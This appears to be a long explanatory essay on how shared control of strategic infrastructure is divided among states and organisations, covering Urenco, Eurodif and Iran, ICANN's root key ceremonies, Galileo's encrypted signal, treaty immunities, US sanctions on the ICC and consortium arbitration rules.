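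An owner could sell its shares only if all three governments accepted the new composition of the company. According to the WISE Uranium Project, the German government told its parliament in December 2013 that it would agree to a sale only once a legal framework protected the technology and prevented the spread of nuclear weapons. No sale followed. The Carnegie Endowment notes that when shares had changed hands before, they had always stayed with governments or companies from the three treaty countries.

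The need for consent probably deserves some of the credit. It made each seller wait for three governments to agree, including one that owned no shares and would receive none of the proceeds. But there is no public record of a formal refusal, and market conditions were also worsening for the sellers. Bannink reports in *URENCO 1970‒2020* that by 2020 the enrichment industry had large overcapacity and Urenco's order book was shrinking. The British and Dutch governments also had their own security worries and might have hesitated even without German pressure.

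Urenco's ownership was still split into thirds in June 2026, when S&P Global Ratings' *Urenco Ltd* (2026) listed the British government, the Dutch government, and RWE and E.ON together as owners. On 13 November 2026, several German newspapers reported that the German government planned to buy RWE and E.ON's third. The day before, the draft 2027 budget had gained a new €4 billion item for buying stakes in energy companies, according to a dpa-AFX report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE. The government and the two companies declined to comment.

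The energy companies reportedly want to leave because Germany has given up nuclear power and Urenco is moving into military work. Citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, Stenlund (2026) writes in *Tysklands energiplan* that the government aims to secure European control of a strategic supplier. A purely financial motive is unlikely, because Urenco paid €300 million in dividends for 2025, so a third of the company would bring in €100 million a year, or 2.5% of the reported price.

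Germany would still have a single vote on the Joint Committee after the purchase, but its government would gain a direct say over Urenco's ordinary business and the company's half of ETC. The government would also find it harder to stay silent on the British request, since the shares would no longer belong to private companies.

### How France came to control Eurodif

Eurodif's members relied on shares in a company, and the way Iran held its shares left it with very little power. Iran had no direct stake. It owned 40% of Sofidif, a joint company with France, which owned the other 60%, and Sofidif in turn owned 25% of Eurodif. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* reproduces these proportions from an American report of 1977. Iran's indirect stake was therefore

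0.40 × 25% = 10%.

France owned 28% of Eurodif directly and another 15% through its share of Sofidif, or 43% in all. But a majority owner normally decides how a company votes, so France could expect to control Sofidif's entire 25% stake.

| Country | Stake in Eurodif | Votes it could control |
|---|---|---|
| France | 43% | 53% |
| Italy | 25% | 25% |
| Belgium | 11% | 11% |
| Spain | 11% | 11% |
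| Iran | 10% | 0% |

Routing Iran's stake through Sofidif gave France a majority that its own investment did not justify, so France could win any vote decided by a simple majority of shares without another member's support. If Iran had held its 10% directly, France would have had 43% of the votes and would have needed a partner, though any one of the other four members would have been enough.

France also hosted the plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, and supplied its technology. In 1974 the shah's government agreed to lend about $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, the state body behind the project, and expected a share of the enriched uranium for the reactors Iran planned to build. French courts would decide what happened to the money if the two countries fell out, so the loan gave Iran less leverage over France than it seemed to.

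### The fight over Iran's money

After Iran's revolution in early 1979, the new government cancelled the shah's nuclear programme and stopped making payments Iran owed under the agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, Eurodif never delivered nuclear fuel to Iran.

Iran demanded its loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled programme, and Sofidif claimed unpaid bills. According to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, the two companies persuaded the president of the Paris commercial court to freeze up to nine billion francs of what France owed Iran. Iran was itself a shareholder in one of the companies.

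Iran argued that a foreign state's property was immune from seizure. The Paris Court of Appeal agreed in April 1982, but France's highest civil court overturned the ruling in 1984. The higher court held that such property could lose its immunity if the state had set it aside for the commercial activity behind the claim. The reactor builder Framatome, which had won an arbitration award against Iran in 1985, also asked the French courts to freeze the loan money.

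In late 1986 France and Iran agreed that France would repay $330 million and that arbitrators would consider the rest, and Iran's parliament approved the arrangement in May 1987, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). Groups close to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon at the time, and many observers linked the repayment to efforts to free them, so arbitration alone is unlikely to explain why France agreed to repay.

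MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reported that arbitrators in Lausanne had ordered Iran in October 1991 to pay about $716 million to Framatome and two other French companies for a cancelled nuclear power station. That claim was separate from Eurodif's. The French and Iranian governments settled the whole dispute at the end of the year. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran recovered a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. Iran also kept its shares in Sofidif.

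Even with interest, the $1.6 billion Iran got back probably bought less in 1991 than the $1 billion had when Iran lent it, because American consumer prices had more than doubled since the mid-1970s. By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and demanded uranium deliveries under the old contract, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. After seventeen years, Iran was still an indirect owner of the plant but could not obtain its uranium.

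### How much the single site explains

All of Eurodif's uranium came from one plant, which gave France the means to cut Iran off. French police could close the plant, French officials could forbid its exports, and Iran had no second source inside the consortium. But the single plant and France's majority may not fully explain why Iran lost, just as having several plants and a veto may not fully explain why Urenco's members were safe.

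But Belgium, Italy and Spain depended on the same plant and had no more power to outvote France, yet they were not excluded in the same way. France had little reason to cut off its European partners, which were paying customers and allies. The plant's location and the distribution of votes therefore cannot explain the refusal by themselves.

Iran's own decisions explain the early years better than French control of the consortium does, because Iran had cancelled the fuel and was no longer paying for it. France's refusal to supply uranium in 1991 is stronger evidence of French control, because by then Iran wanted it. Even that evidence is not conclusive, since Iran had been in dispute throughout the contract and France could argue that the contract had expired.

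Almelo's rules would have helped Iran only partly. A veto would have let Iran block exports, new sites and changes of ownership, and perhaps trade its consent for fuel, but not force a delivery. The duty to fill members' orders would have been more useful, but Iran's unpaid bills would have given the company an argument for refusing, and France could still have stopped the shipment at the border.

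Only a plant in Iran would have secured Iran's access to enriched uranium, and the other members would have had strong reasons to refuse one. Hosting a plant protects a member from its partners but leaves them less protected from that member. Urenco's governments could accept this tradeoff because they were close allies, and because the Netherlands and West Germany had accepted inspections and promised not to build nuclear weapons. No Urenco country has gone through anything like Iran's revolution, so a complete loss of trust among members has never tested Urenco's rules.

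Technology also influenced where each consortium built its plants. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through more than a thousand stages of porous barriers. The process consumes the output of several power stations and is economical only on a huge scale. Centrifuge plants can grow a few machines at a time, so Urenco could divide its production among three countries at a much lower cost. Even if Eurodif's founders had distrusted France more, a second plant would have been very expensive.

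Unanimity was probably easier with Urenco's three members than it would have been with Eurodif's five, although EUMETSAT requires it for some decisions among thirty. The members' interests seem to matter more than their number. If Iran had held a veto after 1979, it could have blocked any decision that required unanimity, and the other four members would have had good reason to leave and form another company without Iran.

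Iran went on to enrich its own uranium despite being denied Eurodif's. From the late 1980s it bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network, and its first machines were derived from centrifuges Khan had studied in the Netherlands. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that they cannot rely on a foreign plant.

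## Keys held by several parties in the internet's root and in Galileo

Urenco's members could each protect themselves with a plant at home, but a system that depends on one secret key needs a different safeguard, because a member with its own copy could use the key without the others. Split custody divides the key among several holders so that none can use it alone. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, adopted a form of split custody for the key that authenticates the top level of those names. The EU controls the encrypted signal of Galileo, its satellite navigation system, through common institutions.

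### How to divide a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462, one for every possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir replaces the locks with algebra. Two points fix a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 4, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each holder one point on the line y = 4 + 3x:

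holder 1: 4 + 3 × 1 = 7;

holder 2: 4 + 3 × 2 = 10;

holder 3: 4 + 3 × 3 = 13, which becomes 2.

The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 11, so 13 becomes 2. Holders 1 and 2 can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its value at x = 0 must be 4. The other two pairs reach the same answer. Holder 1 alone knows only that the line's value at x = 1 is 7. A secret of 0 would give a slope of 7, a secret of 1 would give a slope of 6, and so on, with exactly one line for each of the eleven possible secrets. All eleven are equally likely, so a single holder learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has.

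For larger groups, the method uses a curve determined by k points instead of two, which gives a k-of-n threshold. Blocking use of the key takes n − k + 1 holders, because only k − 1 holders then remain.

| Rule | Holders needed to act | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

In voting terms, k is the quota and n − k + 1 is the blocking minority. A low threshold keeps the key usable if some holders die, lose their pieces or refuse to help, but it also means that fewer holders have to conspire to misuse the key. Holders can also have unequal weight. In Shamir's example of a company that needs three pieces to sign a cheque, the president has three pieces, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president can sign alone, just as a member with a majority of the votes can decide alone.

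Whoever knows the secret can also draw a new curve through it and hand out new pieces. Old pieces do not combine with new ones, so a thief cannot gather a usable set slowly over the years. The remaining holders can use the same step to drop someone from the group.

Many organisations keep the whole key inside a tamper-resistant device and require several people to unlock it. This looks similar to splitting the key among several holders but protects less. The difference matters most if a state seizes the building. The police would find at most one piece of a key split among holders in different countries, whereas the owners of a device that holds the whole key have to hope that it erases itself before anyone breaks in and that the means of unlocking it are somewhere else.

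### A signing ceremony step by step

When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. It starts from the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. Since 2010, a chain of digital signatures has let resolvers check that nobody altered the answer on the way. The chain begins with the root's key signing key, whose public half is installed in resolvers worldwide. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate, guards the private half as part of its work as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

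ICANN faced the same problem as a multinational consortium, though it is not a consortium of states, because the rest of the world had to trust a key kept in the United States. It combined both kinds of protection. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), devices called hardware security modules hold the whole key, and switching one on takes three of seven volunteers known as crypto officers. The backups are encrypted with a second key, which is split into seven pieces, and rebuilding it takes five of them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the same numbers and bars anyone affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, from serving.

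There are two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each has its own devices, its own copy of the key and its own seven officers. About four times a year a group meets at one of them for a signing ceremony:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together unlock the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers open a safe each. One safe contains the devices and the other contains deposit boxes.
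3. Three crypto officers take smartcards out of their deposit boxes. Each box needs two metal keys, one from the officer and one from the administrator, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*.
4. The participants insert the cards into a device one at a time, which unlocks it.
5. They check that a request from Verisign is genuine, and the device signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months.
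6. They shut the device down, seal it in a numbered tamper-evident bag and return everything to the safes.

IANA streams the ceremony and publishes its script and software. The ceremony requires at least seven people, and only the three officers come from outside ICANN and PTI.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries, so no country could supply three officers at either site. The only American officer is one of the seven for Virginia. Two of the seven people who hold the recovery pieces are American, and blocking a recovery would take three. Because either facility can sign, stopping the ceremonies altogether would take refusals from five officers at each, or ten of the fourteen.

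IANA estimates the risk of a conspiracy at less than one in a million, assuming that each trusted person has a 5% chance of being dishonest. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, as the Banzhaf index does for votes. An employer or a government could give all four staff members the same order. Only the officers would then remain as a safeguard, and the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 270.

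The officers also protect less than their ceremony suggests. PTI checks requests to change the root zone, and Verisign makes the changes and signs the result with its own key. If the two companies deleted a country's domain, the process would give no crypto officer a chance to object. The officers' key also played no part when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain in 2022. ICANN's chief executive refused because the organisation had to stay neutral.

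*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options the US government published in 2008, would instead have split custody of the root key among two or more separate organisations, each holding a share. Some of these operators could have been in other countries.

### The jammed safe and the pandemic

The arrangements ran for ten years without serious trouble, then failed twice in three months. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were replacing a lock when one of the safes would not open. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that a locksmith took about twenty hours over two days to drill it open. The officers had already flown in and might have had to leave before he finished. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) named the Virginia facility as a fallback, but the ceremony went ahead in California four days late. Control stayed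 divided because the officers still took part in person. The episode also showed that a locksmith allowed into the room could get past the safe in a few days.

The pandemic did more damage, because officers from several continents could not travel to the ceremony planned for April 2020. The mailing-list message *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Eklund-Löwinder, 2020) quoted ICANN's fallback options, which included a ceremony with only US-based officers and one with staff alone. Another subscriber, Myasoedov (2020), warned that opening the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

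ICANN's board nevertheless approved a staff-only ceremony. Four of California's seven officers sent the means of reaching their credentials to four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area. Seven staff members attended, while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* stressed that each officer had made the transfer separately to a different employee. This kept the roles formally separate, but all four employees worked for ICANN. Once they had the officers' credentials, the staff could use the key without any outsiders, whereas they had previously needed the help of three.

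The officers agreed to this, and there is no sign that anyone misused the key. They also gave up some later influence, because the staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three. The officers could normally withhold cooperation every quarter, but the extra signatures meant the operator could carry on without them until early 2021. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the operator then signed another nine months' worth.

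The operator can act even if the officers do not agree. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the deposit boxes on camera if the officers are "unavailable" and there is no time to reschedule. If neither facility is accessible, staff may generate a temporary key elsewhere and publish it. The procedure is meant for unforeseen events, but it does not distinguish an officer who cannot travel from one who refuses to.

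Drilling the boxes works because the smartcards inside never leave the building. The officers carry only metal keys to the boxes, and every card has the same PIN, which is printed in the written policy. Anyone with the devices, a drill and enough time can therefore get everything needed to operate them. The holders of the recovery pieces keep them elsewhere, but nobody needs those pieces while the devices work.

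A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives controls the practice statement and can make urgent security changes that take effect on publication. The officers have no vote on the committee. At EUMETSAT, by contrast, every member must accept an amendment to the convention. If the operator can lower a threshold by itself, the threshold protects more against a dishonest employee than against the operator.

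### Replacing the key under American law

Davies, who runs PTI, wrote that the design's main purpose is to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it detects a break-in. The latest planned replacement gives some idea of how long that takes. IANA generated the new key in April 2024, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that it first appeared in the root zone in January 2025. The switch to the new key took place as planned on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, reports that some systems were affected and that ICANN was assessing them. The old key is still due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

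Replacing the key took thirty months because resolvers everywhere had to receive the new one first. Branscombe (2026) warned in *Key change* that software with its own domain-name settings, including code written by AI, might miss the change. IANA could replace a stolen key much faster, but any resolver that had not received the new one would reject every signed answer.

ICANN, PTI, Verisign and both facilities are under American jurisdiction, regardless of the officers' nationalities or the replacement plan. The US government gave up supervising these functions in 2016, but a clause of the contract between ICANN and PTI, reproduced by Law Insider, requires the operator to be wholly US-owned and incorporated in California. An American court could order the staff to open the safes, and the emergency procedure has already shown that they can complete a ceremony by themselves.

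American victims of terrorist attacks who had won judgments against Iran asked U.S. courts to give them control of its national domain, .ir, as payment. In 2016 a federal appeals court sided with ICANN and refused, to protect the many third parties who relied on the domain, but it assumed without deciding that a domain could count as seizable property. Although ICANN won, the courts of a single country decided the case.

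The United States could therefore capture the root, but it has little to gain. Resolver operators choose which root key to trust, so an obvious abuse could lead other countries to set up a root of their own. American companies would lose a great deal if the internet's names stopped working the same way everywhere. These risks probably restrain the United States more than the crypto officers do. One 2025 proposal to the network operators' community would move a facility to Switzerland or Singapore. This would give another state's courts some say over one copy of the key, but the copy left in the United States would still work on its own.

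### Who controls Galileo's encrypted signal

The EU built Galileo so that European states would not have to depend on GPS, which the American military runs. Anyone can use Galileo's open signals. Its Public Regulated Service (PRS) is encrypted for users that governments authorise, such as armed forces, police and emergency services, and is harder to jam or imitate than the open signals. A receiver needs valid keys, so whoever issues them can decide who uses the service, just as EUMETSAT can deny weather data.

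An EU decision of 2011 guarantees every member state, the Council and the Commission unlimited and uninterrupted access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service. Each state chooses whether to use the service, and a national authority decides which users in that state may have receivers. A country outside the EU needs two agreements to gain access, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access.

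The Galileo Security Monitoring Centre manages access for the whole system. Its main site is near Paris, with a backup in another member state. Two other centres, at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany, control the satellites and produce the navigation data. The agency in charge of operations has its headquarters in Prague. The EU keeps the details of its key management secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre uses a k-of-n threshold.

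The published safeguards are political. If the use of Galileo threatens the security of the EU or a member state, the Council can vote unanimously to order the operator to act, for instance by restricting a signal. In an emergency, the EU's foreign policy chief can give a provisional order, which the Council then confirms, changes or revokes. France hosts the main security site but has no right to give it such orders alone. If French police took over the site anyway, the other members could use the backup to keep the service running.

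Duplicate sites can still share weaknesses. In July 2019, Galileo's navigation services failed for nearly a week after equipment malfunctioned at both control centres.

### How Britain lost its access

The backup security site was originally at Swanwick in southern England. In January 2018, more than a year before Britain was due to leave the EU, the Commission decided with the member states' support to move it to Spain. Britain had no right to keep the site, even though it had paid about 12% of the programme's costs and a British company had built the navigation equipment for most of the satellites.

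The dispute that followed was mainly about technology. The Commission was willing to discuss access to the signal under the rules for outside countries, but it would not let British companies keep making the security modules or tell Britain fully how they worked. The British government argued that its forces could not rely on a signal whose security they could not check, and threatened to demand about £1 billion back. At the end of November 2018, Theresa May announced that Britain would not use the PRS for defence or critical infrastructure. Its access as a member ended with the transition period on 31 December 2020.

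Britain's exclusion was partly its own choice, because it turned down the limited access it might have had. It had also helped adopt the 2011 rules while it was a member. The remaining states had a reasonable security argument, since a country that knows how the modules work may also know how to defeat them. They also had a commercial motive, because contracts that British companies could no longer hold would go to EU companies. Norway and the United States had also asked for access as outsiders, and better terms for Britain would have set a precedent.

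The majority used its control of Galileo's keys and technology against Britain, which was leaving, but no single member captured the system. Britain could do little to resist. The EU could replace the Swanwick site, and it removed monitoring stations from the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island, both British territories. Britain studied building its own navigation system, expected to cost several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020. Having lost its vote in Galileo, it continued to rely on the encrypted American GPS signal for its forces, although it had no vote in that system.

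Splitting the key among the members would not have helped Britain. Whenever k is smaller than n, the other holders can act without any one member and issue a new key that leaves it out. Requiring all 28 states would have given every government a veto, including Britain's, but a single lost piece could have disabled the service. Britain's position at Urenco was much stronger because the centrifuges at Capenhurst would keep running if its partners cut it off, whereas a PRS receiver cannot use the encrypted signal once its keys expire.

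## Treaty immunities and arbitration when a powerful state objects

ICANN is a Californian corporation, so it has to obey American courts. States that found a consortium by treaty usually grant it immunity, which is a promise to keep their own courts and police away from it. The host state makes this promise in a headquarters agreement, and the other members make it in an immunities protocol, since the consortium may have a ground station, a bank account or travelling staff on their territory. Members also often agree in advance to send disputes to arbitrators and obey the award.

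### What the clauses protect

Intelsat's founders put only an outline of its immunities into the 1971 treaty. Article XV, in the text the United Nations published, exempted Intelsat from national income tax, direct property tax and customs duties on satellites. It also gave officers, some employees and the members' representatives immunity from legal process for what they did, said or wrote in their official functions. The founders left the details to a headquarters agreement with the United States and a protocol among the other members. Both agreements were independent of the treaty and had their own termination terms, so a state might be able to end Intelsat's immunities and remain a member. The United States signed the headquarters agreement in November 1976, almost four years after the treaty took effect. Until then, the members of the old consortium had to continue the immunities they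 had granted under the interim rules.

EUMETSAT's members wrote a fuller text, EUMETSAT's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2017), which took effect in 1989. Its main protections are these:

- The archives are inviolable, so officials may not search or seize them. Archives include data recordings and computer programmes as well as paper.
- No member may requisition, confiscate or expropriate EUMETSAT's property, wherever it is.
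- Nobody may sue EUMETSAT over its official activities, with exceptions for traffic accidents, counterclaims, the enforcement of arbitration awards and any commercial activity.
- Staff are immune from legal proceedings over their official acts, even after they leave. The Director-General is also immune from arrest unless caught committing an offence.
- Members may not apply import or export bans to goods that EUMETSAT needs for its official work.

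The protocol has no article on premises. A host state normally promises in the headquarters agreement that its police will not enter the premises without the director's consent. Some countries must also pass legislation before their courts will apply such promises, as Britain did with the *EUMETSAT (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1988*.

Two of the protocol's articles favour the host state. Article 17 preserves every member's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary in the interests of its security". Germany could cite it to justify entering the control centre in Darmstadt during a crisis, and the other members would have to argue afterwards that the measure was unnecessary. Article 20 lets a member withhold certain privileges from its own nationals, including the Director-General's immunity from arrest. German police could therefore arrest a German Director-General, who would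 still be immune from prosecution for official acts.

Airbus has none of these protections because it is a commercial company under Dutch law. Its founding governments could have tried to give it immunity by treaty, but Boeing would have had good reason to object, as PanAmSat had with Intelsat, and banks and suppliers prefer customers they can sue. In January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle French, British and American investigations, mainly into bribery. Immunity might have prevented those cases, which is a good argument against giving it to a company that sells aircraft. Even an exemption from export bans, like EUMETSAT's, would not have allowed the aircraft sale to Venezuela to go ahead, because the United States would not have been a party to the treaty granting it.

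### COMSAT's immunity in its own country's courts

In 1989 Alpha Lyracom, which did business as PanAmSat, sued COMSAT in New York under American antitrust law. It alleged that COMSAT had conspired with Intelsat's other investors to keep it out of the market. At the time, COMSAT voted in Intelsat's bodies as the American signatory and also sold Intelsat's capacity to customers in the United States as a carrier.

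In *Alpha Lyracom v. Comsat* (1991), a federal appeals court held that COMSAT was immune for its actions as a signatory but not as a carrier. The court let Alpha Lyracom rewrite its complaint to cover only the carrier business. Alpha Lyracom lost on those claims too, and the final appeal was decided in 1997, eight years after the company first sued.

The distinction makes sense as a defence against capture. If an American judge could have punished COMSAT for the way it voted, American courts could have controlled the vote of Intelsat's largest investor. COMSAT could not have agreed with the other members on anything those courts might condemn. But the ruling also protected COMSAT, a private company and the member the others had most reason to fear, from the competition law of its own country.

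The ORBIT Act of 2000 removed the immunities COMSAT had as a signatory, except for acts the company carried out on written instructions from the US government.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed immunity

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) concerned a coal-fired power plant at Mundra in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had agreed to lend $450 million for the plant. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted the air and water and reduced their catches. They sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, for failing to enforce the environmental conditions of its loan. The IFC's internal ombudsman had already criticised its supervision of the project.

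The case depended on the meaning of the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives the organisations it covers the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts in 1945, but since 1976 American law has allowed people to sue them over commercial activities. The IFC argued that it was still entitled to the immunity governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to one, holding that the organisations' immunity shrinks when governments' immunity does.

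Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, feared that the ruling would expose development banks to lawsuits over their core work. The majority replied that an organisation's founders could write broader immunity into its charter. It also noted that a lawsuit must concern commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. When the case returned to the lower courts, the villagers lost on this point because the courts found that the conduct central to their complaint had taken place in India.

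*Jam* has therefore had less practical effect than Breyer feared, but it matters to any consortium that sells a service from an American base. Intelsat's treaty required it to provide capacity "on a commercial basis", so under the rule in *Jam* the 1945 act would have given it little protection for its main business, and it would have had to rely on its headquarters agreement. The president can also limit or withdraw an organisation's immunities under the act by executive order, without the other members' consent.

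### Who can hold an immune organisation to account

The villagers' case also shows why many lawyers distrust immunity. An organisation that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful, and the people it harms may have no vote in it and no contract with it.

EUMETSAT's members dealt with this partly through waivers. The Council must waive the organisation's immunity when keeping it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not prejudice EUMETSAT's interests. The Director-General must waive staff immunity under the same conditions. The weakness is that the Council itself decides whether both conditions hold in a case against its own organisation. A simple majority of states could presumably make that decision, so no single member could force or block a waiver.

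Contractors have better protection than bystanders. EUMETSAT must put an arbitration clause in all its written contracts except those with staff. Someone without a contract whom EUMETSAT injures must persuade a member state to take up the case, because only a member state can begin an arbitration under article 22. The commercial exception would help some of these people, and anyone hit by one of EUMETSAT's vehicles can sue in an ordinary court.

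Employees who cannot sue an international organisation in national courts because of its immunity can usually take their claims to a staff tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether this was enough in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two men whom an outside firm had placed at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt asked German labour courts to recognise them as agency employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts accepted it. The European Court found no breach of the men's right to a hearing, largely because they had reasonable alternatives, including the agency's own appeals board. Since then, whether claimants have an alternative has been an important test when European courts decide whether to respect an organisation's immunity. Many organisations send staff disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization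 instead of an internal body, because an outside tribunal is harder for any one employer to influence.

Tribunals and arbitration give injured people a hearing without giving one member's judges power over the consortium. A general waiver of immunity would help more people, but most of the cases would probably go to the host state's courts.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

These immunities bind only the states that have granted them. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, shows what a state that has granted none can do. The United States has never joined the court. The ICC is not a consortium in the sense used here, but it has a headquarters agreement with its host, the Netherlands, which has not seized its files or arrested its staff.

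The United States objects to the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member countries. Under its founding treaty, the court can prosecute anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory. The dispute worsened in 2024, when the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister over the war in Gaza. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) traces the American position to an old principle that no state is bound by an international tribunal's judgement without its consent. The court has claimed "objective personality", meaning it exists in law even for states that never joined. The article treats this argument as somewhat daring but points out that any single state may try foreigners for such crimes, so a group of states should be able to pool that power. Even if the court is right, its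 legal existence does not oblige the United States to give it immunity.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and the prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. American individuals and companies need a licence to provide services to anyone under these sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that his British bank accounts had been blocked. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. Both accounts could be largely true, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while Khan lost his email account. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect him.

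The court's immunities did not protect it in either version. They would have stopped Dutch police from taking its servers, but they do not require a software company or a bank to keep a customer. The court prepared by paying staff three months' salary in advance, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Banks are harder to replace than software, because non-American banks also need access to dollars and so tend to avoid people under American sanctions.

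On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Mr. Sanctions, a blog that tracks such measures, reports in *October 9, 2026* (2026) that the United States had already sanctioned 17 people under the same order. The new sanctions block any court property that is in the United States or held by Americans. DAWN (2026), a campaign group suing the Trump administration over the sanctions, says that Americans who deal with the court without a licence risk up to twenty years in prison.

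The Treasury issued four licences that soften the immediate effect of the sanctions. One covers telecommunications and business software, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office* (2026), a notice from the office that administers American sanctions. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that another lets the court keep operating for 180 days, to give its members time to show progress on American concerns. That period ends on 7 April 2027. The Treasury has therefore left the court's software alone for now, but it is using the deadline on the court's other operations to bargain with its members.

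The International Criminal Court's 125 member states began their annual assembly on 30 November 2026. They had moved it from New York to The Hague because of sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions on some delegations, according to *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (ICC, 2026). The United States could affect who attended a meeting on its territory. In *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* (ICC), the assembly's bureau had called for the sanctions to be revoked immediately.

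*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the court's members expected to choose someone to lead talks with Washington but not to agree on reforms. However, several diplomats said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be clarified. If the members do narrow that power, the United States will have changed what the court does without having a vote in it.

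Two legal defences remain, and neither rests on the court's immunities. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them. That leaves the decision to American courts. The other defence is the European Union's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists. DAWN urged the EU to use it and warned that European banks were moving closer to abandoning the court. But when the EU applied the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

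### How an arbitration works

Arbitration is meant for disputes inside an organisation, where the members have already agreed to it. Annex C of the Intelsat treaty set out the procedure:

1. Before each regular Assembly, every member state could nominate two legal experts. The Assembly chose eleven of them for a standing panel.
2. A state with a complaint sent a written case to the other side and named one arbitrator.
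3. The other side had sixty days to name a second. If it did not, the chairman of the panel chose one from the experts whom the states had nominated.
4. The two arbitrators had thirty days to agree on a president from the panel. If they failed, either could ask the chairman, who had ten days to choose.
5. The tribunal heard the case in private, mostly in writing. At least two of the three arbitrators had to support its decision.

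A member state could take another member state or Intelsat to arbitration without the other side's consent. A government that wanted to take another country's investor, such as COMSAT, to arbitration needed that investor's consent. Outsiders such as PanAmSat could not use the procedure.

If each side's arbitrator supported the side that had named him, the president decided the case. This favoured the smaller members, because the president came from a panel that the states had chosen with equal votes, whatever their share of Intelsat's traffic. If a state stayed away, the other side could ask for a decision in its own favour, though the tribunal first had to satisfy itself that it had jurisdiction and that the case was sound in fact and law. If a state withdrew its arbitrator to stall, the remaining two could finish without him. The tribunal's decision was binding, and if it annulled a decision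 of one of Intelsat's bodies, the annulment bound every member.

EUMETSAT forms a new arbitration tribunal for each dispute. Under article 15 of its *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation* (2017), any member can demand arbitration against another member or EUMETSAT once the Council has failed to settle the dispute. Each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators then have two months to choose a chairman, who may not come from a country in the dispute. If either deadline is missed, the president of the International Court of Justice makes the appointment, or the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration does if the parties cannot agree to ask the president. The award is final and cannot be appealed.

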